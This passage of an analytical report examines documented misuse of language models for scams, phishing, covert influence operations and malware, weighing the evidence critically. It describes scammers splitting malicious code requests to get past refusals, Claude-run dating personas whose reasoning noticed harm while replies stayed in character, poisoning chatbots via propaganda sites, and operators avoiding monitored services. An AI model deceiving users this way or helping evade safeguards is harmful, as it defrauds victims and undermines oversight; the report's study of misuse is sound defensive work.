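| Building trust | Invented biographies, romantic messages, replies in a persona's voice | Fake websites, messaging accounts, workers |
| Taking money | Demands for fees, forged documents | Bank accounts, cryptocurrency wallets |
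| Running the business | Translation between staff, accounts, reports on targets | Premises, managers, recruits |

Scammers used forged documents in several cases. An operation called "False Witness" targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. The scammers invented at least six law firms that offered to recover the money, and had ChatGPT produce a fake membership card for the New York State Bar Association. They also passed off one of their websites as that of the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), where the FBI collects reports of online fraud.

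OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network that probably worked in or around the Cambodian city of Poipet. Its members ran investment, romance and gambling scams, and posed as police officers collecting fines. They generated images of passports, legal notices, share-purchase confirmations and a cryptocurrency trading screen. The scammers' messages suggest they dealt with hundreds of targets and some victims lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify the losses.

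Scammers asked for translations more often than forgeries. OpenAI found in October 2025 that most of their requests were for simple tasks of this kind. One Cambodian network wrote a whole group conversation in Chinese, in which an "investment expert" talked with several eager investors, and translated it in a single block. The scammers then posted it from about half a dozen WhatsApp accounts to make a lone target think they had joined a lively group of traders. OpenAI's *Operation "Wrong Number"* (2025) describes another network that had ChatGPT write job offers in six languages, including Swahili, Kinyarwanda and Haitian Creole. The offers promised high pay for trivial tasks such as liking social media posts.

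Free translation software existed long before ChatGPT, so what language models add is translations that sound natural rather than stiff. Natural wording may matter a great deal to a scammer who claims to be a lawyer from New York, but it matters less in an advertisement. OpenAI concluded that how a scam reached its targets played a significant part in its success, regardless of how much the scammers used AI.

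Scam operations also used models for office work. The managers of Date Bait used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, and to write daily reports that gave each target a "kill" value, the sum they hoped to extract at the end. A scam centre in Myanmar used it to assign desks and dormitory places, according to OpenAI. Users in the Poipet network used it to keep records of workers' debts and disciplinary fines, and some of their conversations referred to escape attempts. This help lets a criminal business manage more workers across more languages, but a threat model that covers only the messages victims receive would leave it out.

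### Automating the conversation

Workers are one of the main costs of a long scam. Traffickers took Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man, to a scam centre in Myanmar, where he had four days to make each target fall in love with "Ella", a 28-year-old from Singapore. His account comes from an investigation by the Associated Press and the documentary series FRONTLINE, republished by ChinaTechNews as *How global scammers use U.S. tech to fleece people* (2026). Koorimannil used software built on American AI models and chatted with more than 100 people in a typical shift. Records he smuggled out show that he targeted about 50,000 people in a month.

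At 100 people a day, he could have talked with at most about 3,000 people in a month, so most of the 50,000 probably received an opening message and never got into a conversation. The investigation also found that scammers who bought specialised software of this kind, built mainly on ChatGPT and Gemini, took in tens of millions of dollars while using it, though some of them would have earned money without it.

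One network went much further in replacing workers with a model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report from the company that makes Claude, describes a Chinese studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 personas run by Claude exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people. Matching that volume would take about 170 people, each handling 1,000 messages a day. Users bought coins to continue their conversations, so each probably lost much less than the victim of an investment scam.

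The studio still needed gig workers to convince users that the app was genuine by taking video calls and following them on social media. About a quarter of the profiles belonged to these workers. Another company's model suggested three replies at a time for them to choose from.

Claude's safeguards did little to stop the scheme. The operator's instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-play or companion app, and nothing in a single conversation showed that the user was paying under false pretences. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, the model's written reasoning identified the harm, for example when a user disclosed a serious illness, but its replies stayed in character. Anthropic selected its cases because they were notable and novel, so this one is evidence that scammers can automate courtship on a large scale, but not that they usually do.

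A language model posing as a romantic interest can also be persuasive. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) compared a language model with human operators in week-long text conversations. Participants complied with the model's request 46% of the time and with a human operator's 18% of the time. However, participants' savings were not at risk, and people who would grant a smaller request may still refuse to give a stranger money.

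### Phishing in experiments and in real inboxes

Phishing is easier to study than romance scams because researchers can count clicks. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model could do the work of a skilled attacker. The researchers' software searched the web for information about each target, compiled a profile and wrote a personalised email. The profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases. The researchers divided 101 participants into four groups and recorded how many clicked on a link.

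| Emails the group received | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Arbitrary phishing emails, for comparison | 12% |
| Emails by human experts | 54% |
| Emails that AI researched and wrote alone | 54% |
| AI emails with a person's help | 56% |

Each group had only about 25 people, so the true rates could differ from these by 20 percentage points, and the experiment cannot show that AI equals the experts. But it does show that personalised emails did far better than arbitrary ones, whoever wrote them. The model's main advantage is therefore its lower cost, since it can research and write to thousands of people while an expert works on a few. Models had also improved since an earlier experiment by Heiding and others, in which 30% to 44% of recipients clicked on GPT-4's emails, compared with 69% to 79% for emails that people designed by hand.

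Click rates depend heavily on the participants and the emails. Heiding and Lermen later used chatbots to write phishing emails for 108 older volunteers, and 11% fell for them (*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, 2025). The experiment did not compare these emails with human-written ones, so it does not show whether using AI made them more effective.

Nobody knows what share of real phishing emails AI writes. Barracuda found AI far less often in business email compromise than in spam. Business email compromise is the category closest to the targeted emails in the experiments. Estimates for phishing in general vary widely. Hoxhunt, which sells anti-phishing training, estimated that AI wrote between 0.7% and 4.7% of the 2024 phishing emails it analysed. Its competitor KnowBe4 found some use of AI in 82.6% of phishing emails from the following winter. The two companies examined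 different emails, and "some use of AI" is a much looser standard than AI authorship.

AI-written phishing emails can get high click rates in experiments and still be rare in practice. The experiments show what happens when an attacker uses a model well, but real attackers may still be making money from old templates. Real emails also have to get past filters, and a click leads to a loss only if the victim then gives up a password or sends a payment. Detectors may also miss the most fluent and carefully personalised AI emails, which could make them seem rarer than they are.

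Bengio and colleagues consider it very likely that AI contributed to a recent rise in phishing and related attacks, because models can clearly do the work and several sources have seen attackers use them. This is good reason to believe that AI played some part, but it doesn't show how much of the rise AI caused.

### What the loss figures can show

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) gave the first official American count of AI-related complaints. IC3 received just over a million complaints about internet crime in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion. According to PPC Land, 22,364 of those complaints concerned schemes that referred to AI, with losses of more than $893 million. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* gives separate figures for fraud, so average losses can be compared.

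| IC3 complaints in 2025 | Number | Reported losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All internet crime | 1,008,597 | $20.9 billion | about $20,700 |
| Online fraud | about 453,000 | $17.7 billion | about $39,100 |
| Complaints that refer to AI | 22,364 | $893 million | about $39,900 |

The average loss in AI-related complaints is almost twice that for all internet crime, mostly because IC3's overall figure includes many complaints about crimes other than fraud, which tend to involve smaller losses. The difference is much smaller when AI-related complaints are compared only with other fraud, so the overall gap is weak evidence that AI makes scams more lucrative.

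AI-related complaints made up about 2% of the total, but this doesn't measure how many scammers used AI, since many victims of AI-assisted scams won't know AI was involved. Other victims may wrongly suspect AI, or may be reporting a scam that merely advertised an "AI trading robot". The count also includes cloned voices and fake videos, which have little to do with language models.

The crime categories are also hard to match to the cases. IC3 lists losses of $8.6 billion to investment fraud and $929 million to confidence and romance scams. A victim whose online lover recommends a fake cryptocurrency exchange could reasonably report the loss under either category. OpenAI found that operators in Poipet used dating personas to introduce this kind of investment.

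The US Federal Trade Commission received reports of $12.5 billion in fraud losses in 2024. The agency estimates that total losses that year, including unreported ones, were nearly $200 billion, according to ChinaTechNews. The gap between the two figures depends on an assumption about how many victims don't report fraud. Because the gap is so large, a modest increase in victims' willingness to report could look like a surge in fraud.

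Losses reported to IC3 rose by about $4.3 billion (26%) in 2025. Even if all the losses in AI-related complaints were new, they would account for only about a fifth of the increase. Growth was also faster before ChatGPT. According to the FBI's earlier annual reports, losses rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, and then took three years to double again. AI may still have had an effect, since growth might have slowed further without it. Cryptocurrency, the spread of scam compounds and greater willingness to report could also have raised the totals.

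To isolate the effect of AI, researchers would need to compare losses it should have affected strongly with losses it should have affected less. For example, they could compare speakers of a language that few scammers wrote well with English speakers in the same country. If losses had doubled in the first group between 2022 and 2025 but risen by 60% in the second, the extra 40 percentage points would be some evidence of an effect, provided that losses in the two groups had previously grown at similar rates. IC3's published totals do not allow such a comparison.

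Bengio and colleagues also find little systematic data on how frequent or severe criminal use of AI-generated content is in general. Individual cases are well documented, including some in which executives transferred millions of dollars to impostors. Most of the evidence comes from incident databases rather than population surveys, so the rise in reported incidents since 2021 may partly reflect press coverage.

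### Checking for scams with ChatGPT

Language models may also prevent fraud, which a count of misuse does not measure. OpenAI says that people use ChatGPT to identify and avoid scams millions of times a month, and that it saw the model correctly identify every scam operation in its October 2025 report. It estimates that people use ChatGPT this way up to three times as often as they use it for scams. If "millions" means at least two million, this implies that people use ChatGPT for scams at least about 670,000 times a month.

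The true ratio is probably less favourable. Someone who asks whether a text message is a scam reveals the purpose of the request, while a scammer who wants a romantic message translated looks like any other customer. OpenAI acknowledges that much suspicious activity falls into this "gray zone". It did not explain how it made the estimate or what it counted as one use. Even an accurate ratio would be a poor measure of the balance of harm, because one translated advertisement can reach thousands of people, while a check usually protects one person, who may already have been suspicious.

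### Foreseen but ranked too low

Forecasters expected fraud. Brundage and colleagues suggested in 2018 that attackers might not need to speak the victim's language, and this has held up well, since translation became scammers' most common request. The forecasters' main error was giving fraud too little priority. OpenAI put spam and phishing last on its list for GPT-2, and its first detection tools for GPT-3 and Codex had other targets.

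There was already some reason at the time to rank fraud higher, since a fraudster needs so few victims that even a small improvement in messages could be worth paying for. Later cases support this reasoning, because scam networks repeatedly adopted the models for routine work. But these cases do not show that fraud has caused more AI-related harm than propaganda, since nobody has measured how much of the money scammers would have taken without the models.

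Forecasters were less accurate about how fraudsters would use the models. They mostly imagined an attacker automating a single deceptive message. They said little about criminal businesses with supervisors, departments and captive workers, which would use the same chatbot to court a victim, forge a legal notice and record an employee's debts.

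## 2024 to 2026: Elections and covert influence operations

In 2024, countries with about half of the world's population held national elections, the first on that scale since ChatGPT's release. This made them the first large test of the forecasters' main fear, automated propaganda.

### The 2024 elections

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, published the best-known figure on AI's share of election-year misinformation in December 2024. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, wrote that AI content on elections, politics and social topics had made up less than 1% of all fact-checked misinformation during the year's major elections, including those in the United States, India, Indonesia and the European Union.

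The figure is reassuring about fake pictures and videos, but it is much weaker evidence about language models. Fact-checkers examine only a small share of posts. They can sometimes tell that a picture was AI-generated, but a false sentence looks much the same whether a person or a model wrote it, so they would usually have counted a machine-written rumour as ordinary misinformation. Meta also counted fact-checkers' ratings instead of views, and it had an interest in showing that its platforms had coped. Clegg's comments on influence operations are more relevant to text. Meta had removed about 20 new covert operations in 2024 and found that the networks using generative AI had made only incremental gains in productivity and output.

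In December 2024, Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed WIRED magazine's collection of 78 uses of AI in elections around the world. In half of the cases they found no intent to deceive. Journalists in Venezuela, for example, had used AI-generated newsreaders to protect themselves from government retaliation. For the deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that similar content would have been cheap to make without AI. They also cited the News Literacy Project, an American educational organisation, which had found "cheap fakes", made with simple methods such as putting a false caption on a real video, seven times as often as AI-generated content.

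Their review is good evidence that the fakes that attracted attention seldom needed AI, but weaker evidence about text, because WIRED's collection was mostly images, audio and video that somebody had noticed. The cost comparison also fits a single fake better than a network of websites, where the savings come from generating thousands of articles.

In May 2024, researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, reported signs of AI-enabled interference in 19 of the 112 national elections they had examined since January 2023. They later found 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election, and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined. They compared election results with poll predictions and saw no clear sign that AI had changed an outcome.

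This comparison could reveal only a large, late effect. Polls are often wrong by two or three percentage points, so a smaller shift would be indistinguishable from polling error. If a false story had changed people's minds a month before the vote, the polls would already have reflected it. After the US presidential election, the institute again found no evidence that AI-enabled disinformation had measurably altered the result, but it warned that there was too little data to be sure.

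Simon and Altay's 2025 review combined such findings with older research on persuasion. They argued that none of the main reasons for alarm, including the quantity, quality and personalisation of AI-generated misinformation, took into account how hard it is to reach voters and change their minds. The review contains no new measurements, so it shares the limitations of the studies it draws on. Simon and Altay had made much the same case with Mercier before the 2024 elections, but the elections then tested their prediction, and it held up reasonably well.

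In December 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the presidential election after the government released intelligence documents describing a coordinated TikTok campaign for the surprise winner, Călin Georgescu. The documents described payments to influencers and about 25,000 accounts that became very active shortly before the vote. If the documents are accurate, the campaign's strength came from how it distributed its content, and lowering the cost of writing that content would have helped little.

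### How the Breakout Scale works

Model developers can see covert text that fact-checkers miss. To describe how far it spread, OpenAI and Anthropic both use the Breakout Scale, which the disinformation researcher Ben Nimmo published through the Brookings Institution in 2020. Nimmo joined OpenAI as an investigator in 2024.

The scale classifies an operation by how many platforms it uses and whether its content "breaks out", meaning that people outside the operation's own accounts and initial community take it up. In the examples below, the operation spreads an invented story about poisoned tap water.

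| Category | How far the content has spread | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | Fake accounts on X share the story with one another |
| Two | Several platforms without breakout, or one platform with breakout | The operation also posts the story on Facebook and Telegram, but nobody else takes it up |
| Three | Several platforms, with breakout on more than one | Real neighbourhood groups on Facebook and Telegram share it |
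| Four | Beyond social media, into other media | A radio station reports it as fact |
| Five | Amplification by a celebrity or politician | A member of parliament demands an inquiry |
| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | The city shuts off the water |

The categories only rank operations, so a Category Four operation cannot be read as twice a Category Two operation. The scale does not measure audience size, persuasion, or how much of an operation's success came from AI. A false report on a radio station with 500 listeners belongs in Category Four, while a post that a million people see on one platform may stay in Category Two. An operation that reaches a politician through a forged email would get the same rating whether a model or a person wrote the email.

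### From comment spam to a fake institute

OpenAI's first detailed set of influence cases, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (May 2024), describes two operations from Russia, one from China, one from Iran and one by STOIC, a commercial company in Israel. One Russian operation, which OpenAI called "Bad Grammar", posted short political comments on Telegram. The other, known as Doppelganger, used ChatGPT to write comments in five languages and turn news articles into Facebook posts. The Chinese network, Spamouflage, also used ChatGPT to research social media activity and fix code.

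According to OpenAI, all five operations produced more text, with fewer language errors, than their staff could have written alone. Some also wrote replies to their own posts to make them look popular. But none rose above Category Two. Propagandists had adopted language models within 18 months of ChatGPT's release, as forecast, but without the large increase in audience that had been feared.

An Iranian operation aimed at the US presidential election also drew little engagement. OpenAI's *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* reports that the operation generated comments about candidates on both sides, and that most of its posts received few or no likes, shares or comments. OpenAI placed it at the low end of Category Two. OpenAI (2025) described tweets by STORM-2035, an Iranian operation whose accounts posed as Latinos. A typical tweet got 150 to 350 views and no likes, and OpenAI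 rated the operation Category One.

Ratings can also be too high. OpenAI put a Russian operation called "Stop News" in Category Three partly because it appeared to have partnerships with other organisations. In *Operation “Stop News”* (2025), OpenAI later judged that the partnerships were probably fictional. Propagandists have reason to exaggerate their reach to clients and superiors, and an investigator who relies on their claims may overstate it too.

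OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), published in June, describes two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. The operators of one, which OpenAI calls "Data Center Bandwagon", probably worked for a private technology company with provincial governments as clients. Posing as Americans, they posted comments and comic strips that blamed AI data centres for rising electricity bills, alongside links to genuine news reports. The other group, "Tech and Tariffs", generated cartoons attacking US trade policy, with instructions to show Donald Trump but not Xi Jinping. Related accounts falsely claimed that someone had stolen their ChatGPT data.

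OpenAI rated the operation "Tech and Tariffs" Category One. It published no rating for "Data Center Bandwagon", but found little authentic engagement with either. OpenAI has an interest in this subject, since it needs data centres and was a target. Its report acknowledges that the public was already concerned about energy prices and that the operators were trying to exploit that concern. Without that acknowledgement, readers could easily mistake a few fake accounts for the source of a real dispute.

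In August 2026, OpenAI exposed a much more elaborate operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, which presented itself as an expert community based in Israel. The institute published a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia and listed famous scholars such as Noam Chomsky and Francis Fukuyama among its experts. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* reports that the list included at least three of the council's current or former experts, none of whom had heard of the institute.

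The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts promoting the website, and they plagiarized articles for the website itself. OpenAI checked 36 articles and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet. One, on migration policy, carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food chemistry. Another text on the site referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition". Germans call it the traffic-light coalition, and *svetofor* is Russian for "traffic light", so somebody had probably run a Russian text through a poor translation program. Goldstein and colleagues had expected language models to eliminate plagiarism and misused idioms, but both appeared on this website even though its operators had a good model.

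OpenAI put the campaign at the lower end of Category Three. The institute's posts generally drew few views, but related Telegram channels had roughly 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI said a few real people in Israel may also have represented the institute at conferences, and that it could not determine their relationship with the operators in Russia.

### The "false front" operations

OpenAI gave its highest ratings in October 2026. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* names a Russian operation "Dark Clark" and an Iranian one "Bogus Bylines". Johnson reports that OpenAI gave Dark Clark a 5 and Bogus Bylines a 4 (*OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*, 2026). Lautman notes that Dark Clark was the first Category Five operation that OpenAI had reported disrupting (*OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation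 With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, 2026).

Dark Clark's operators ran the Social Research Center, which claimed to study relations between India and Latin America. They used an invented identity, Mia Clark, to hire, pay and direct researchers in the region, who apparently believed the centre was genuine. OpenAI found more than 60 articles that the centre had published, many containing original research by these employees.

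The operators also spread forgeries. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that they used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings. In one fake recording, the Ukrainian consul in Ecuador seemed to insult Ecuadorians. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, they released another in which a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied this.

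Their widest-reaching scheme began with emails to schools in Peru. Posing as the regional education authority, the operators told schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. At least one school held such an event, according to a Peruvian news outlet. A Polish publication then reported on it, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament proposed an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera. OpenAI based its assessment of the scheme's reach on this political response, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

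The result fits Category Five, and arguably Category Six, because holding a school event is a concrete action. But the rating is poor evidence that language models have made propaganda more effective. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and AI-generated fakes were a minority of their work. In some reports, they also exaggerated their successes or claimed credit for events they had not caused, although OpenAI confirmed the articles about the Peruvian event and the politician's response. OpenAI said that both operations closely resembled complex operations from before AI, but that AI made some of the work easier.

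Dark Clark also conflicts with Goldstein and colleagues' forecast that models would reduce the need to hire freelancers. Dark Clark's operators had a capable model but still hired people, presumably because a chatbot can't easily interview local experts or give an invented institute real staff.

The Iranian operation is better evidence for the forecasters' predictions. Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to write pitches to editors and polish long articles, mostly about the war between the United States and Iran. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under these names at about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. NBC News counted at least 21 by four of the fake authors in the Middle East Monitor, a British publication, according to NPR. Another fake author posted on Daily Kos, an American political site, but in a community section that anyone can use without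 editorial review.

A hundred articles in 15 months is fewer than seven a month, which one or two human writers could manage, so the operators gained less from the model's speed than from the quality of its English. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that a similar Iranian operation would have struggled much more a few years earlier to write text that legitimate outlets would publish. If so, better writing helped the operators distribute their articles as well as saving them work, a possibility usually left out of the bottleneck argument.

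The effect on readers is less clear. One of the outlets had nearly two million Facebook followers, but the articles often attracted few comments or reactions. Publication alone moved the operation out of the social media categories. The operators' batches of English and Persian comments on social networks drew little attention, although this was the kind of misuse that forecasters described most often.

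### Anthropic's nine cases

Anthropic also covered influence operations in its September 2026 threat report. Anthropic rated eight of its nine cases on the Breakout Scale.

| Operation | Some of the uses of Claude | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-run radio content in the Central African Republic | News scripts, staff contracts, forged government documents | Four |
| Three Iranian state propaganda bodies | Campaign manuals, posts under false identities | Three |
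| Campaign for the Awami League in Bangladesh | Invented news for livestreams | Three |
| Campaign linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | Testimony for a UN session, reports for a sham charity | Three |
| French advertising agency | Articles for about 70 fake news sites | Two |
| Turkish technology company targeting Malaysia | Voter targeting, software for about 1,000 fake accounts | Two |
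| Network linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group | Impersonation of an activist, profiles of people in Iran | Two |
| Political campaign in Kenya | Batches of 50 tweets in the voice of ordinary citizens | One |
| Staff and contractors of Russian state media | Articles, captions and broadcast scripts | Not rated |

The French agency came closest to the flood of text that forecasters had feared. It published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages under the names of invented journalists and promoted them through more than 300 accounts on X. It sometimes rewrote the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences. Most of the articles Anthropic identified attracted little visible engagement.

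The Russian operator in the Central African Republic had a much better way to reach people through Radio Lengo Songo, an FM station that already had an audience. An investigative group had found that the Wagner mercenary company created the station in 2017. The operator used Claude to write pro-Russian material that sounded local, and even to score staff on their political loyalty. Claude could increase how much one employee produced. Across its cases, Anthropic found the widest authentic reach where state media distributed the content.

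The ratings are not entirely consistent. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi campaign in Category Three because videos matching the campaign's output appeared on several platforms, although Anthropic found no evidence that they had reached a wider audience. Such a campaign would normally be Category Two under Nimmo's definitions. Anyone who combines Anthropic's and OpenAI's ratings could therefore mistake a difference in judgement for a difference in reach.

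Anthropic sometimes closed an operation's accounts before the operation had built an audience. Low reach may then be a result of enforcement, so it does not prove that the operation would have failed.

Goldstein and colleagues' forecast about marketing firms that sell propaganda has held up well. Such companies appear throughout these cases, including STOIC in Israel, the advertising agency in France and the technology company in Turkey. The Kenyan operator used the same instructions to advertise retail brands. OpenAI thought Bogus Bylines also looked like work for hire. These are a selection of detected cases, so they cannot show what share of influence operations private companies run.

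### The 2026 US midterms

The United States held midterm elections on 3 November 2026, less than four weeks after OpenAI described the false front operations. Several operations that OpenAI and Anthropic had exposed in the preceding months addressed American audiences. The Chinese accounts had posted about electricity prices and tariffs, the French agency had targeted the United States among other countries, and the Iranian operators had written about American politics, though less than about the war. Judging by the two companies' reports, none of these operations was mainly an attempt to influence the midterms.

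This record is encouraging, but it covers only two developers' models and ends before the last weeks of the campaign, when fact-checkers have the least time to answer a false story. A good comparison with 2024 would need figures like Meta's for the share of fact-checked misinformation that was AI content, preferably with text counted separately.

### A Russian site before and after GPT-3

Most cases show that propagandists used a model, but not what it changed. To find out, Morgan Wack, Linvill and two colleagues compared articles from DCWeekly, a website with ties to Russia that posed as an American newspaper, before and after it began using GPT-3 in September 2023. Their study appeared in the journal *PNAS Nexus* in 2025. Recorded Future had linked the site to the CopyCop network.

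After adopting the model, the site produced more disinformation and covered a wider range of subjects. Wack and colleagues had Americans read articles from before and after the change, and the articles written with AI were about as persuasive as the earlier ones. These findings are some of the best evidence that the forecasts were right about production. But they come from only one site, and the war in Gaza began within weeks of the change, which could also have led the site to publish more and on different subjects.

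DCWeekly also shows how bulk text can help a propagandist indirectly. In December 2023 the BBC reported that the site had helped spread a false story that associates of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought two yachts with American aid money. Some members of Congress repeated the claim. The model was probably most useful for filling the site with rewritten news, which made an invented story appear to come from a working newspaper. Forecasters who imagined thousands of persuasive articles mostly missed this use, which can work even if hardly anyone reads most of the articles.

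### Persuasion in a laboratory and reach in the world

Further experiments have confirmed the forecast that chatbots can change political opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues showed this for policy issues, and Hause Lin and colleagues tested it on candidates in a study that *Nature* published in December 2025. About two months before the 2024 US election, Lin's team had 2,306 Americans talk to a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about 10 points.

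The larger of the two American effects was about four times the effect earlier studies had measured for political advertisements. But a 3.9-point move on a scale of support does not mean that 3.9% of voters changed sides. A committed Trump supporter who moved from 5 to 9 would still vote for Trump. The participants had also agreed to take part in a study and gave the model their attention.

A propagandist has to get people's attention before a model can persuade them. Suppose, using invented figures, that a good conversation changes the votes of two people in 100, and that one stranger in 200 is willing to have one. To change 10,000 votes, the propagandist needs 500,000 conversations, which means approaching 100 million people. Doubling either the model's persuasiveness or the share of strangers who reply would halve the number of people to approach.

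From late 2024, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI accounts to test persuasion on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to dispute it. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, and some claimed false identities, such as a trauma counsellor. A draft paper reported that the accounts changed people's minds three to six times as often as human commenters did. The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, which caused a scandal because the researchers had not asked anyone's permission. The researchers then decided not to publish the paper.

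Most of the people the accounts argued with had not noticed that they were talking to a model, so models can evidently persuade strangers outside a laboratory. But the forum's members had asked to hear opposing arguments, and that openness to persuasion is rare in political discussions.

An operator can also exploit the trust people already have in someone else. In Anthropic's case involving the Iranian opposition network, an operator had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and imitate his style. Claude then held live political conversations with the activist's contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to an AI-assisted account. This is close to the personalised conversation that Kapoor and Narayanan worried about. Anthropic did not establish whether the conversations changed anyone's mind, and the operation stayed in Category Two.

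In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) similarly concludes from the evidence as a whole that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that it remains uncertain whether the campaigns influence public opinion.

### Propaganda for chatbots to repeat

Some propagandists now appear to publish for language models, an audience that few forecasters considered. The Pravda network's websites automatically republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin channels in dozens of languages. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, exposed an early version of the network in February 2024. A year later the American Sunlight Project, a US research group, estimated that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year.

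The sites were awkward to use and attracted few visitors, so the group suspected that they were meant for machines. If a developer collects the articles as training data, a model may learn false claims from them. A chatbot that searches the web may also find an article and repeat its claims immediately. The group called attempts to influence large language models (LLMs) in this way "LLM grooming". If they succeeded, chatbots would deliver the propaganda to people who had never heard of the sites.

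In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread. It asked about each story as a neutral user, as someone who assumed the story was true, and as someone who wanted to produce disinformation. The chatbots repeated the false story in 33% of the 450 answers. NewsGuard also quoted John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow who had run DCWeekly, as saying that pushing Russian narratives could change AI worldwide. His remark shows that the idea appeals to propagandists, but it doesn't prove that the network was built to change AI.

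Maxim Alyukov and colleagues disputed the danger in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* later that year. They put their own questions to four chatbots and collected 416 answers. Only 5% repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to the network's sites, often to say that they were unreliable. The references appeared mainly in answers to questions about obscure claims that reliable outlets had not covered. The researchers therefore blamed "data voids", subjects on which a search finds little trustworthy material, and argued that the evidence did not show successful manipulation.

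NewsGuard's method helps explain the difference between 33% and 5%. It chose stories that the network was known to have spread, and two-thirds of its questions were leading or malicious, so its result is closer to a stress test than to the experience of an ordinary user. The explanations also overlap, because a propagandist can find a data void, or create one by inventing a story that nobody else has written about, and then fill it with hundreds of pages. If chatbots repeat those pages, the propagandist has exploited the lack of other sources. Developers may find it easier to counter this propaganda than to fix a lack of good information, since they can exclude known propaganda sites from search results, though new sites cost little to set up.

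A marketing firm working for the Israeli government seems to have tried the same approach. *Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching* (Orr Bueno, 2026) describes the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, a fake American think tank that the firm created. The institute published more than 100 reports without named authors in little more than a week, apparently to influence search engines and AI assistants, which can process far more reports than people would want to read.

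### Whether poor detection hides larger effects

Bengio and colleagues concluded in the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* that, in experiments, AI-generated content can be as effective as human-written content at changing beliefs. They found that malicious actors were using AI for manipulation, but not yet widely. They also warned that evidence about real-world effects is limited, partly because AI-assisted manipulation is hard to detect. The small effects in the public record may therefore partly reflect undetected manipulation.

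Linvill thinks Dark Clark's operators helped get themselves caught by using ChatGPT as a shortcut. A more careful group would have kept that work off a monitored service. OpenAI has also reported that a Chinese strategy for covert online operations emphasises open-weight models running on local computers, where no provider can observe them. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent careless operators, who may also be worse at propaganda.

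Poor detection explains why authors go unidentified better than it explains why few large audiences have been found. If a false story spread to millions of people, journalists and fact-checkers would probably notice it even if they did not know who or what wrote it. Something similar happened with Dark Clark. Fact-checkers had examined one of its false claims by March 2026, and the Bolivian government denied another in May, months before OpenAI connected both to the same Russian operators. A gradual change in opinion would be much harder to notice because it might involve no single viral story, and the Breakout Scale would not register it.

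## 2025 to 2026: Cyberattacks and weapons

Cyberattacks should be easier to count than the effects of propaganda, because a company usually learns eventually that its customer records were stolen, while a slow change in public opinion can go unnoticed. However, victims seldom know whether the attacker used a language model.

For years there was little sign that language models helped attackers much. OpenAI had built early detection tools for malware (malicious software) written with Codex. In January 2023 the security firm Check Point found people on criminal forums sharing malware they had made with ChatGPT, and some of them seemed to know little about programming. Some feared that such people would become capable attackers. But in February 2024, after OpenAI and Microsoft investigated five state-backed groups, OpenAI said its models gave attackers only limited, incremental help beyond existing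 tools.

OpenAI similarly reported in October 2025 that it had found no new tactics and no evidence that its models had given attackers new offensive capabilities. It had banned Russian-speaking criminals who were developing malware, Korean-language users whose activity resembled North Korean operations, and Chinese-language users whose targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry. The models refused openly malicious requests, so the users asked for pieces of code that also have innocent uses and probably assembled them elsewhere.

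The finding that attackers gained no novel capability doesn't rule out an increase in harm, because they could do much more damage by using existing methods on more targets. OpenAI also couldn't check what the attackers did with the code once it left ChatGPT.

### Extortion and espionage with Claude

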